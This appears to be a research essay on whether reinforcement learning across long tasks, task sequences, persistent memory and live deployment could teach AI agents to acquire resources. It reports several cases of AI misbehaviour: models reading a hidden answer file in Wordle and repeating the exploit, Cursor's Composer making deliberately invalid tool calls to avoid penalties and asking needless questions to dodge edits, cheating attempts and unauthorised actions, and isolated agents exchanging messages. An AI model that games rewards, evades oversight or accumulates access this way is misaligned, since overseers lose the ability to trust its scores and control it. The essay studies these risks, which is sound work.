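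The pace of growth is better established than any single time horizon. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR little evidence for an upper limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

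Multiplying a model's time horizon by ten isn't equally hard at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cheating also complicates the scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more of these attempts than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

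METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam contrasts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours with internal data from Google and OpenAI, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, but even a tenfold difference in speed wouldn't close the whole gap.

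METR's time horizons are weak evidence of whether agents acquire resources. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that few of its original tasks noticeably involved using a limited resource efficiently. In the other tasks, an agent has little reason to spend two hours securing more compute, and its success rate doesn't show whether it did.

### How long training runs are

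METR measures task length by how long people take, and it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task horizon does not show that training episodes last 16 hours. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in four hours, too soon for the cache in the example to be worthwhile. A model may also succeed at tasks longer than any in its training, so its horizon does not show how long its training tasks were.

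Research papers usually limit a training attempt by turns, each of which is one response from the model, and by tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) and *VSearcher* (2026) cover agents that search for information, while *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) and *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) cover agents that repair code. Their limits on a single attempt differ widely:

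| Work | Limit on turns or tool calls | Limit on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* | 10 turns | 8,192 |
| *VSearcher* | 30 tool calls | About 30,000 |
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | 60 turns | 65,536 |
| *Doing More with Less Tokens* | 200 turns | 131,072 |

At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a model would take about 44 minutes to write 131,072 tokens, and text returned by the environment uses up part of that allowance. A long time limit can also overstate how much an agent does. *VSearcher* allows two and a half hours for each attempt, because running many attempts in parallel slows them down, but the agent can make at most 30 tool calls. Under a 200-turn limit, a resource the agent acquires on turn 10 can help on at most 190 later turns of training, whatever the model can do after release.

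Developers may also test agents on longer runs than they train them on. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* gives its agents 150 turns in testing and 60 in training, and notes that earlier coding agents also had shorter runs in training than in testing. Short runs reduce the computing needed to make several attempts at each task, and they can make learning more stable. All four are research projects, and some had small budgets. A full run for the small search agents cost $120 to $140 in rented computing. The largest AI companies can afford much longer episodes, so these projects are weak evidence about them.

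### One score for thousands of actions

At 20 turns an hour, a four-day task takes 1,920 turns. If the grader gives one reward at the end, the simplest training methods credit every turn equally, whether it secured an extra server, helped fix a bug or wasted time. *AgentJet* (2026), a paper on a system for training agents, points out that an agent may call tools and change its surroundings over many turns before it receives any reward, and that treating the episode as one flat sequence can credit the wrong turns.

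The effects of useless turns cancel out over many attempts, but this takes longer when the runs are longer. If each turn pushes the weights by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, the 1,920 turns of a four-day task typically add up to a push about 44 times as large as a single one (the square root of 1,920). Training has to average out this noise before the effect of securing the server becomes clear. In a four-hour task of 80 turns, the combined push is only about 9 times as large as a single one. Each four-day attempt also takes 24 times as long, so the same machines complete far fewer attempts in a given period.

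How much this matters depends on how much the resource helps. By the measure used earlier for the search tool, if an acquisition raises the chance of passing by one percentage point, it can take 2,500 attempts for the noise to fall to the size of the gain, however long the task is. For a four-day task, that is 10,000 days of running time. For a gain of 30 points, about three attempts are enough. An agent rewarded only at the end of a task would probably learn small useful habits, such as saving a login, long after it learned to make preparations that often decide the outcome.

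A single score can also provide no training signal. When a method compares attempts at the same task and all of them fail, none is better than average and the update is zero. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, 16 attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that, in experiments with small language models, about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when only the final outcome was rewarded, compared with about 95% under a method that gives credit for intermediate progress.

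The task horizon affects which tasks developers can train on. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a developer's training tasks divided in the same way, only the tasks with mixed results would update the model. As horizons grow, more of the very long tasks will give mixed results, and developers can then train on them using only a reward at the end.

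Developers can also reward progress during the task. Suppose the grader of the four-day task gives points every four hours for the work done since the last check. If early actions get credit for all later points, the agent that built the cache takes the lead after about ten hours, and training no longer depends on a single grade after 96 hours. If actions instead get credit only for points from the same four-hour block, the task is in effect 24 separate four-hour tasks. Building the cache then lowers the agent's score in the first block by 1.5 hours' worth of work and gets no credit for later points.

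An intermediate reward can change which resources are worth acquiring. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract a small penalty whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already seen in the same attempt. In simulations of household tasks and online shopping, this raised success rates and reduced invalid and repeated actions. In a coding task, the same penalty would apply to rereading an unchanged file but not to opening a new one, so an agent might gather a little more information than the task needed. The task reward would limit this, because time spent on irrelevant files leaves less for the work.

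Value estimates take a different route. A developer trains a second network on past attempts to predict the final reward from the agent's current position. Training can then credit an action with the change in that prediction:

advantage ≈ r + γV(next position) − V(current position)

Here V is the prediction and r is any immediate reward. Suppose securing the fifth server raises the predicted chance of passing from 50% to 56%. With γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the action receives a credit of 0.06 immediately, so luck over the next 1,900 turns no longer obscures its effect. This works only if the network has learned from earlier attempts that a fifth server helps. If it has only learned to associate extra servers with success, it may also credit the agent for servers that the task doesn't need.

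### Knowing what would help and acting on it

An agent may not pursue a resource even when it has the information to see that the resource would raise the return. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that choose a worse action still carry information about which action is better. They used three language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, without further training. In one setting, the agent has 24 steps to cross a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles and sees only the neighbouring cells at each step. In the other, it shops on a simulated website for at most 15 steps and receives a single reward at the end, based on how well its purchase matches the request.

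The researchers first measured how good each action was. On the grid, they used the length of the shortest remaining route, given the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, they let the model continue 40 times from each candidate click and averaged the final rewards. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activations to predict either this measure or which of two clicks scores higher on it.

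On the grid, the probe identified the better action while the model chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of situations, and the reverse happened in 8.3% to 12.7%.

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use in making its choices. When Luo and colleagues changed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the model's choices did not change in a consistent way. The researchers got better results by learning how activations normally differ between better and worse options and adding those differences during a run. The smaller Qwen model's success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

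These tasks didn't involve acquiring resources, and 24 steps is much shorter than four days. But if the same gap exists in longer tasks, an agent could have information showing that two hours of preparation would be worthwhile and still start work immediately. Its failure to prepare would then be weak evidence that it can't judge the value of preparation. Training might only have to connect that information to the agent's choices, which could take fewer attempts than teaching it the value of preparation from scratch.

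OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model for very long tasks that took more unauthorised actions because it was more persistent. Training it to retain its instructions over long runs helped. This is evidence that the model was persistent, but it doesn't show that training had rewarded the model for acquiring anything.

### How far longer tasks go on their own

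Preparation that is too slow or resource-intensive to be worthwhile in a task of a few hours can be worthwhile in a longer one. Agents can learn to prepare early if developers train them on enough long tasks and the training assigns credit to actions taken far enough back. If everything is reset at the end of the task, though, the cache is worth starting only while more than ten hours remain. Lengthening the task from four days to four weeks would move that cutoff later but not remove it.

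Developers also have some choice over what counts as one task. METR wouldn't call a thousand one-hour maths problems a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but how much an agent gains from acquiring resources depends on how much work one score covers. An agent that answers a company's support requests for four days under a single final score may do hundreds of short, easy jobs. A login it saves during the first job can help with all the others, much as it would if the jobs were separate tasks with a shared score and the login carried over between them.

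## What changes when memory and files carry over between tasks

A company's support agent may handle hundreds of separately scored requests on a system that nobody resets in between, so a login it saves during one request is still there for the next. Whether training rewards the agent for saving the login depends on two kinds of carry-over. *State* carries over when files, memory, credentials or balances survive into the next task. *Credit* carries over when rewards from later tasks count towards actions in earlier ones. In the break-even condition, the survival probability s describes the carry-over of state, while the credit window N and the discount factor γ describe the carry-over of credit. Developers can allow either without the other, and most of the evidence about persistent agents concerns state alone.

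### Why surviving state may teach nothing about acquisition

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by comparing four attempts at the same task. All four attempts start with a copy of the agent's notes file, which contains a login the agent saved during an earlier task.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the inherited login | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
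| Score without it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score minus average, in either case | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The login adds 0.1 to every score, which benefits the user. It also adds 0.1 to the average, so the gain disappears when training subtracts the average from each score. The advantages are the same with and without the login, and so are the updates if the agent takes the same actions. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation, but that is 0.1 in both cases, so the advantages still match.

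None of the four attempts contains the action that saved the login, so that action gets no credit for the improvement.

The result changes if the login helps only the attempts that use it. Suppose attempts 1 and 3 open the notes file and score 0.9, while attempts 2 and 4 ignore it and score 0.5. Training now reinforces opening the file and using the login, but still gives no credit for having saved it. An agent could become good at exploiting leftover credentials this way, and it might generalise from using logins to saving them, even though saving them isn't rewarded.

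Inherited state can reduce how much an agent learns. If a test is scored pass or fail and the login lets all four attempts pass, the update is zero, as it is when all four fail.

Predicting the reward with a second network, instead of averaging over attempts, usually leads to the same cancellation. The network learns to predict a higher score when the notes file contains a login, and training subtracts that prediction from the actual score. The credit would not cancel if the network also predicted rewards beyond the end of the task. Saving a login would then raise the prediction and earn credit immediately, before any later task had taken place. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some agents learned to cooperate with their later selves at a discount factor of zero, which is a further reason not to assume that scoring tasks separately stops credit from passing between them.

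### Training on whole task sequences

Training can credit the agent for saving the login if the developer runs several complete sequences of tasks and compares them. The agent saves the login during the first task in some sequences but not in others, so the later tasks no longer all start from the same state.

In *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), Romain Froger and co-authors tested agents on sequences of tasks. According to a short news article by Voss (2026), *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned two established benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carry forward. Agents became less reliable as old context and mistakes built up. After training on such sequences, a method the team calls Seq-RL, agents were more reliable and did better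 in new domains without further training.

What Seq-RL implies for acquisition depends on its reward rule, which Voss doesn't give. If the agent is rewarded on each task only for that task's score, it learns to cope with whatever earlier tasks left behind. If the reward also includes scores on later tasks, the agent learns what to leave behind for them too. Voss describes an improvement in reliability but gives no scores, and either rule could produce that improvement, so his account doesn't show that Seq-RL rewards acquisition.

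Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, do state their rule. They trained Qwen language models, made by Alibaba, on sequences in which the agent alternates between solving a task and updating a short text, called a hint, that it will see in later tasks. The return for each task is the mean of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks in the sequence. For task i in a sequence of K tasks, this is

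Gᵢ = (rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_K) / (K − i + 1)

Training compares this return with the average at the same position in other runs of the same sequence. Suppose the agent runs a sequence of three tasks four times and saves the login during the first task in two of those runs. With the pass rates from the billing example, the expected return at the first task is (0.58 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.727, in the runs where it saves the login, and 0.6 in the other two. Saving the login therefore receives an advantage of about +0.063, compared with −0.01 if each task were scored separately.

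The agent earns only a small reward for formatting the hint correctly, so nearly all the reward for writing a useful hint comes from later tasks. Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of the grid game FrozenLake in which the agent moves by choosing A, B, C or D. Each new environment assigns the letters to the four directions at random, and the agent has to try the letters to learn which direction each one stands for. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the first task from about 18% to 45%. Any agent's success on that task is limited because it starts without knowing the assignment. On the fourth task, when the agent could use its own hint, training raised the success rate from 28% to 76%.

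A larger model with the same kind of training nearly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a newer Alibaba model, on later tasks in simulated science and engineering environments. Companies that want agents to improve on the job therefore have a commercial reason to give actions in one task credit for results in later ones. Training on a sequence of tasks can also provide more rewards than training on one very long task, since twenty scored tasks supply twenty rewards and a four-day task graded only at the end supplies one.

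### How several attempts at one task can share credit

Other methods let credit cross between repeated attempts at a single task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each problem. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the problem restarts from the same initial state. If gₙ is the return within attempt n, training credits the first attempt with

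G₁ = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

The factor of 0.6 is a discount per attempt, separate from the discount per step. It gives the agent a reason to use the first attempt partly to gather information. Jiang and colleagues compared this agent with one trained on independent attempts with the strongest standard method they tried. The percentages below are the shares of problems solved within one, two and three attempts.

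| Environment | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Independent attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | Shared credit | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, a simulated shop | Independent attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, a simulated shop | Shared credit | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Independent attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
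| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Shared credit | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In MineSweeper, the success rate of the agent with shared credit was 7.9 percentage points lower on the first attempt and 19.3 points higher by the third. If a solution is worth 1 on the first attempt and the discount factor is 0.6 per attempt, the expected return is about 0.60 for the shared-credit agent and about 0.54 for the other. With a discount factor below roughly 0.36, the loss on the first attempt would have outweighed the later gain.

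This resembles an agent giving up reward on the current task to acquire a resource, information, for later ones. It also fits that the agent tried a wider variety of moves than the one that had learned from independent attempts. But some of the drop on the first attempt could be because training put less weight on solving the problem straight away. There was no drop in Sokoban, where the agent can see the whole board from the start.

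The exact rule affects how much an agent should sacrifice. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one and adds discounted returns from later attempts. With two attempts, and no discounting within them, the return credited to the first is

R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁) = (1 − γ)R₁ + γR₂

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. Suppose the agent lowers its first score by c to raise its second by b. Under the formula that Jiang and colleagues use, this increases the return if γb > c. Under *MAGE* it does so if γb > (1 − γ)c. At γ = 0.6, the later gain has to be at least 1.67 times the sacrifice under the former and only 0.67 times under the latter. At γ = 1, the first score drops out of the *MAGE* formula, so an agent could neglect the first attempt entirely.

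*Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen and looks for ways of updating memory and choosing actions that give the highest average score over the last few attempts. If only the last three of ten attempts count, the agent can spend the first seven gathering information without lowering that average.

Files can also persist within one long episode. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), a sequel to the paper whose discounted return appeared in the first section, clears the agent's context whenever it nears its limit but keeps the workspace until the episode ends. Before each clearing, the agent has to write down whatever it will need afterwards. Because these notes survive in the workspace, rewards later in the episode can reinforce writing good ones.

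| Work | What survives | Scores that count towards an early action |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A short text that the agent writes | The current task and all later ones, averaged |
| Jiang and colleagues | Past attempts and reflections | The current attempt, and later ones at a discount |
| *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* | The agent's memory | The last few attempts only |
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* | Files in the workspace | Rewards in the same episode |

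These methods mostly carry over information. Jiang and colleagues restart the problem each time, and *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* resets the environment before every attempt, so an agent could not keep a balance or a reserved server. The results show that language agents can learn to collect and record useful information when later scores count, but leave open what the same training would do with money or compute. A text note can hold a password, though, and if the account behind it also carried over, the rule in *Connect the Dots* would credit the agent for writing the password down.

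Training across attempts also takes longer, because an attempt that builds on an earlier one can't start until that one finishes, while independent attempts can run in parallel. Jiang and colleagues needed about twice the training time for the same number of attempts. This gives developers some reason to keep sequences of attempts short.

### Reset-free robot learning

Researchers who train robots encountered the difference between state and credit earlier, because a person usually has to reset the physical scene, for example by putting the ball back on the table or lifting the robot out of the corner. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trained a second controller to return the system to its starting state after each attempt, so the main controller could practise again. Running the main controller without resets failed, even when every action was reversible. In one simulation, it never learned to catch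 a ball that started below the cup.

Later methods gave the second controller different goals. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) describes some that seek states the robot has not visited before and others that return it to states from human demonstrations. It contrasts this reset-free work with continuing reinforcement learning, which tries to maximise reward over the agent's whole lifetime. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) belongs to the reset-free group. Its robots train with few resets, but it evaluates them by the ordinary return from one attempt. Removing resets was meant to save human labour, which did not require the robot to value what it left behind.

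*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* (2025) distinguishes dividing training into episodes from resetting the simulated robot, though researchers often do both together. In the published version, *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, a learning method without episode endings did as well as or better than the episodic one after small changes to the rewards. The same method ran into failures when the robot's body was not reset either. For these robots, carrying over the body's state caused more trouble than crediting actions for rewards further in the future.

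The 2026 benchmark *CRONOS* tests OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, on four tasks in a row in the same scene. Plain fine-tuning of such models fails without resets, according to the *CRONOS* project page, but choosing carefully when to use a limited number of resets helps. Models trained with resets four times as far apart did about as well on the first task as models trained with frequent resets, and better on the rest. On familiar sequences, OpenVLA succeeded on the second task 40% of the time after training with the less frequent resets and 26% after training with frequent ones. For SpatialVLA, the rates were 33% and 18%.

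These gains don't require an agent to get credit in one task for what it did in another. A robot that often starts with objects lying where the last task left them gets practice at untidy scenes, even if each task is scored separately. Froger and his co-authors' more reliable agents could have improved for the same reason.

### What carry-over is worth to current agents

The gain on each later task, b, depends on how much an agent benefits from inherited state. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) measured this benefit in machine-learning research. Five agents worked through short sequences of related tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind a data set, and had 30 minutes for each task. In one condition, the agent continued in the same session with all its files. In the other, it started every task in a new session with a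 clean workspace. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

The researchers scored the final solution on hidden data, out of 100. They also measured search efficiency, which is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes and counted as zero until it had a valid solution. The figures below are the persistent agent's lead, in points.

| Agent | Search efficiency | Final solution |
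|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Persistent agents made faster early progress, but the fresh ones mostly caught up. On average, the lead fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 at the deadline. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier when its state persisted. At a score of around 70, having a solution for an extra 9.2 minutes out of 30 adds about 21 points to search efficiency, which is roughly its whole lead on that measure. When Qin and colleagues measured from the first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score, the persistent agents no longer had an advantage.

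The value of b therefore depends heavily on what the grader measures. Inherited state added almost nothing to the final-solution scores of four of the five agents, so b would be close to zero for them if reward came only from the final solution. It would be substantial if reward fell with time or tokens, or if the deadline were tight. Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping useful notes lowers the current score by 2 points. Kimi K3 gained 0.4 points on the final solution, so the notes would take five later tasks to make up for that loss if only the solution were scored. It gained 21.3 points in search efficiency, so a single later task would be enough if efficiency were scored instead. These gains come from everything that carried over, so a single note or script would presumably add less.

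The comparison doesn't measure c, since the persistent agents kept their sessions without having to do anything extra. It is also limited evidence of the benefit, because each sequence had only three to five tasks and the researchers ran each comparison once for all but one agent.

More time per task seemed to reduce the value of persistence. In one family of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in both search efficiency and the final solution shrank as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour. An agent with enough time can rediscover which forecasting method works, so it loses little by starting fresh. Carrying over access or funds could stay valuable in long tasks even when carrying over lessons does not, because an agent can't rediscover a permission that only an administrator can grant, or money that it no longer has. Qin and colleagues tested only the carry-over of lessons.

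Agents also vary in how well they choose what to keep. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which small grid puzzles disappear for a while and then return with new inputs. Every wrong answer or requested example uses up part of a budget, so an agent that kept something useful should use less of the budget when a puzzle returns. When three agent programs running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna decided for themselves what to keep, they saved at most 1.7 points of the budget. One of them never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. After the researchers told them to keep one working program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the part of the budget that learning could save.

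The agents could evidently use saved work, and a plain instruction was enough to make them keep the right kind. They didn't do this unprompted, which fits the idea that training had rewarded them little for what they left behind, though the test didn't examine how they were trained. Because the agents already have the ability, acquisition could quickly become more common if a developer started to reward it.

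### When inherited state makes results worse

Real carry-over sometimes has a negative value, whereas the break-even condition assumes that b is the same positive number for every later task. On 46 returns to a puzzle, one of the Continual-ARC programs recalled notes that named the puzzle, and it solved 52% of these while using 72.7% of the budget. On the 129 returns without such notes, it solved 81% and used 37.8% of the budget. The notes may have misled the program, or it may have kept notes mainly on harder puzzles. With memory switched on, the same program also ran code much less often, about 2.7 times per puzzle compared with 15.4 at its lowest effort setting. *Told what to keep, they keep it* interprets this as memory crowding out work.

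Qin and colleagues tested how the relevance of memories affects agents by giving them written summaries from earlier tasks, either in the same sequence or in an unrelated one. Relevant summaries improved the first solution for three of four agents but slowed the same three down overall. In individual runs, very specific advice kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a weaker type of model, and other agents replaced a robust solution with one that fitted the visible data too closely.

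Lessons stored as weights can also mislead an agent. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores lessons in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer can load or remove. On 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, this raised accuracy from 38.8% to 55.8%. However, loading an adapter from the wrong kind of task made the agent perform worse than loading none, so the method selects an adapter by comparing task descriptions.

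The average benefit then depends on how often the resource fits the task. If a saved lesson adds 5 points on related tasks and takes away 3 on unrelated ones (invented numbers), it helps on average only when more than 37.5% of later tasks are related. When later tasks are mixed, acquiring a resource may not be worthwhile even if everything saved survives and every later score counts. An agent that can tell when a lesson applies avoids most of the loss, so better judgement would raise b without any change in the training design.

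*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis jobs, reset the working environment once partway through each job and compared later answers with those from uninterrupted runs. The reset helped in jobs where the agent had been doing badly and hurt in those where it had been doing well. This pattern would make sense if the reset removed errors as well as useful work. But part of it could be chance, because the researchers grouped the jobs by the accuracy of the uninterrupted runs. Jobs with unlucky runs would tend to score higher on any second run, and jobs with lucky runs lower.

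Agents in the same test took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a job than early on. *LongDS-Bench* suggests that they relied on their earlier results and checked them less. An early mistake could then affect many later answers. This gives owners a reason to wipe an agent's state occasionally, and every wipe lowers s.

### An exploit that the agent remembers

An agent can keep information it should not have for as long as it can keep a useful script. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of earlier games. The models could also access a set of files, including a hidden one that contained the answer. Reading it counted as reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

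Three models, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 such series. They often needed several games to find and use the file. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the file in this setting.

The model may cheat again because it already knows where the file is, having had to explore to find it the first time. This simpler explanation fits as well as Roth and colleagues' description of the behaviour as addictive. Cheating may also have been more likely in some series from the start, which would raise the rate of repeats even if one game had no effect on the next. To separate these explanations, experimenters could tell a model where the file is without letting it use the file first.

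Either way, memory greatly increases how often an exploit occurs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in any game and uses it from then on. Over ten games it will cheat in about 4.1 on average, compared with 1 if it forgets everything after each game. The models' weights did not change during the test, so the behaviour could recur without a reward. In separate single games, models hacked less often when told not to, but they still did it sometimes.

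Wiping saved state between games would force a model to search again, unless the information carried over some other way. State can also pass between runs that a developer meant to keep separate. For example, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026.

If a developer trained a model on such a series of games, the scoring rule would determine which part of the exploit it learned. If each game were scored separately, using the file would earn reward in every game where it helped, but a long search in the first game would get no credit for wins in the other nine. A single score for the whole series would give the search credit for those wins too. Suppose the search lowers the chance of winning the first game by 30 percentage points, and knowing the file's location raises the chance of winning each of the nine later games by 20 points. On average, searching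 would then lose 0.3 wins under separate scores but gain 1.5 under a shared score, so training on the shared score would teach the model to look for hidden files as soon as a series begins.

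## What changes when models learn from deployment

In the task sequences described so far, the developer chose which task came next. A model that learns from deployment gets its next tasks from users, and its earlier behaviour affects which users return and what they ask for. After a company releases a model, users or markets respond to what it does, perhaps by keeping an edit, complaining or cancelling a subscription. The company converts those responses into reward and updates the model. The new version then serves customers and edits codebases that the old version has already changed.

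In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a deployed system which still receives reliable feedback should never stop learning, partly because its own actions keep changing its environment. For example, a recommendation system changes its users' tastes by repeatedly showing them certain content. An agent could also change its environment in ways that make later tasks easier, such as by getting a customer's permission to run commands without asking each time. That permission would help both the agent and whichever version replaces it. Whether training rewards the agent for obtaining it depends on how the developer trains on user interactions.

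### Weights, memory and the choice of version

A company can update the model's weights directly. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a system that does this behind an ordinary chat interface by collecting records of the agent's live work and training on them in the background. Each record is a single attempt, because users don't normally repeat a request to give the developer several results to compare.

A company can also freeze the weights and update what the agent stores. *Learning on the Job* (2026) turns the feedback from each episode into short written insights, which the agent retrieves when they are relevant. Corrections raised the pass rate of the stronger of its two models from 24.8% to 39.7%. Written lessons can record links between events that a numerical reward would miss. If the records show that jobs went faster after a customer granted a permission, a single note could recommend asking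 for it, without the need to average over thousands of attempts. The two methods can also be combined. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use stored experience.

Companies also compare versions of a model on live users and keep the one that does better. The comparison credits the whole version without identifying which action made the difference. If it runs for a month, everything that happens to a version's users in that time counts towards the result, even if each weight update in training was based on only one reply. Selection among versions can therefore have a much longer credit window than the training that produced them.

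### Cursor's live training

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, updates weights from live use several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

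0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1% more accepted suggestions overall, so the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

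*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the training data fully or almost fully *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from the same version that Cursor is updating. The feedback is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

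Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error. They suggest that live training made the agent slightly more useful, but they give little information about what else it learned.

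### Two exploits that avoided penalties

Jackson and colleagues describe two behaviors that Composer learned and Cursor didn't want. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a command that its software couldn't parse. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them.

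Training can't have reinforced the broken calls directly, because discarded examples produce no update. Plausibly, valid calls on hard tasks usually ended in a negative reward, which made valid calls less likely and broken calls more likely as a result. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A quirk in the reward function meant that returning to the edit was never worthwhile. Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward, without which the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

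Neither exploit gathered a resource. A broken call let Composer avoid a penalty on the current task but gave it no permission, file or balance that could help with a later one, so the later benefit b in the break-even condition was zero. The broken calls did affect which examples reached training, so a deployed model can learn behaviour that changes its own training data without anyone intending it. This falls short of learning to acquire resources, but it shows that live training can expose flaws in a reward that its designers had missed.

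Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for failures that annoy users, but less so for acquisition that they don't see or don't mind, such as a permission they granted weeks ago and forgot. Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate.

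### How far the reward reached

Tab's basic objective scores one suggestion in one situation, and Behdin and colleagues call it a single-step reward. Jain adds that the reward Cursor uses in practice also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to show more suggestions. This extends the reward beyond a single suggestion, but only within the same piece of editing.

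Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. On long jobs, Cursor has the model summarise its progress whenever its context fills up. Training then applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so a step can be credited for a result that comes many steps later in the same job.

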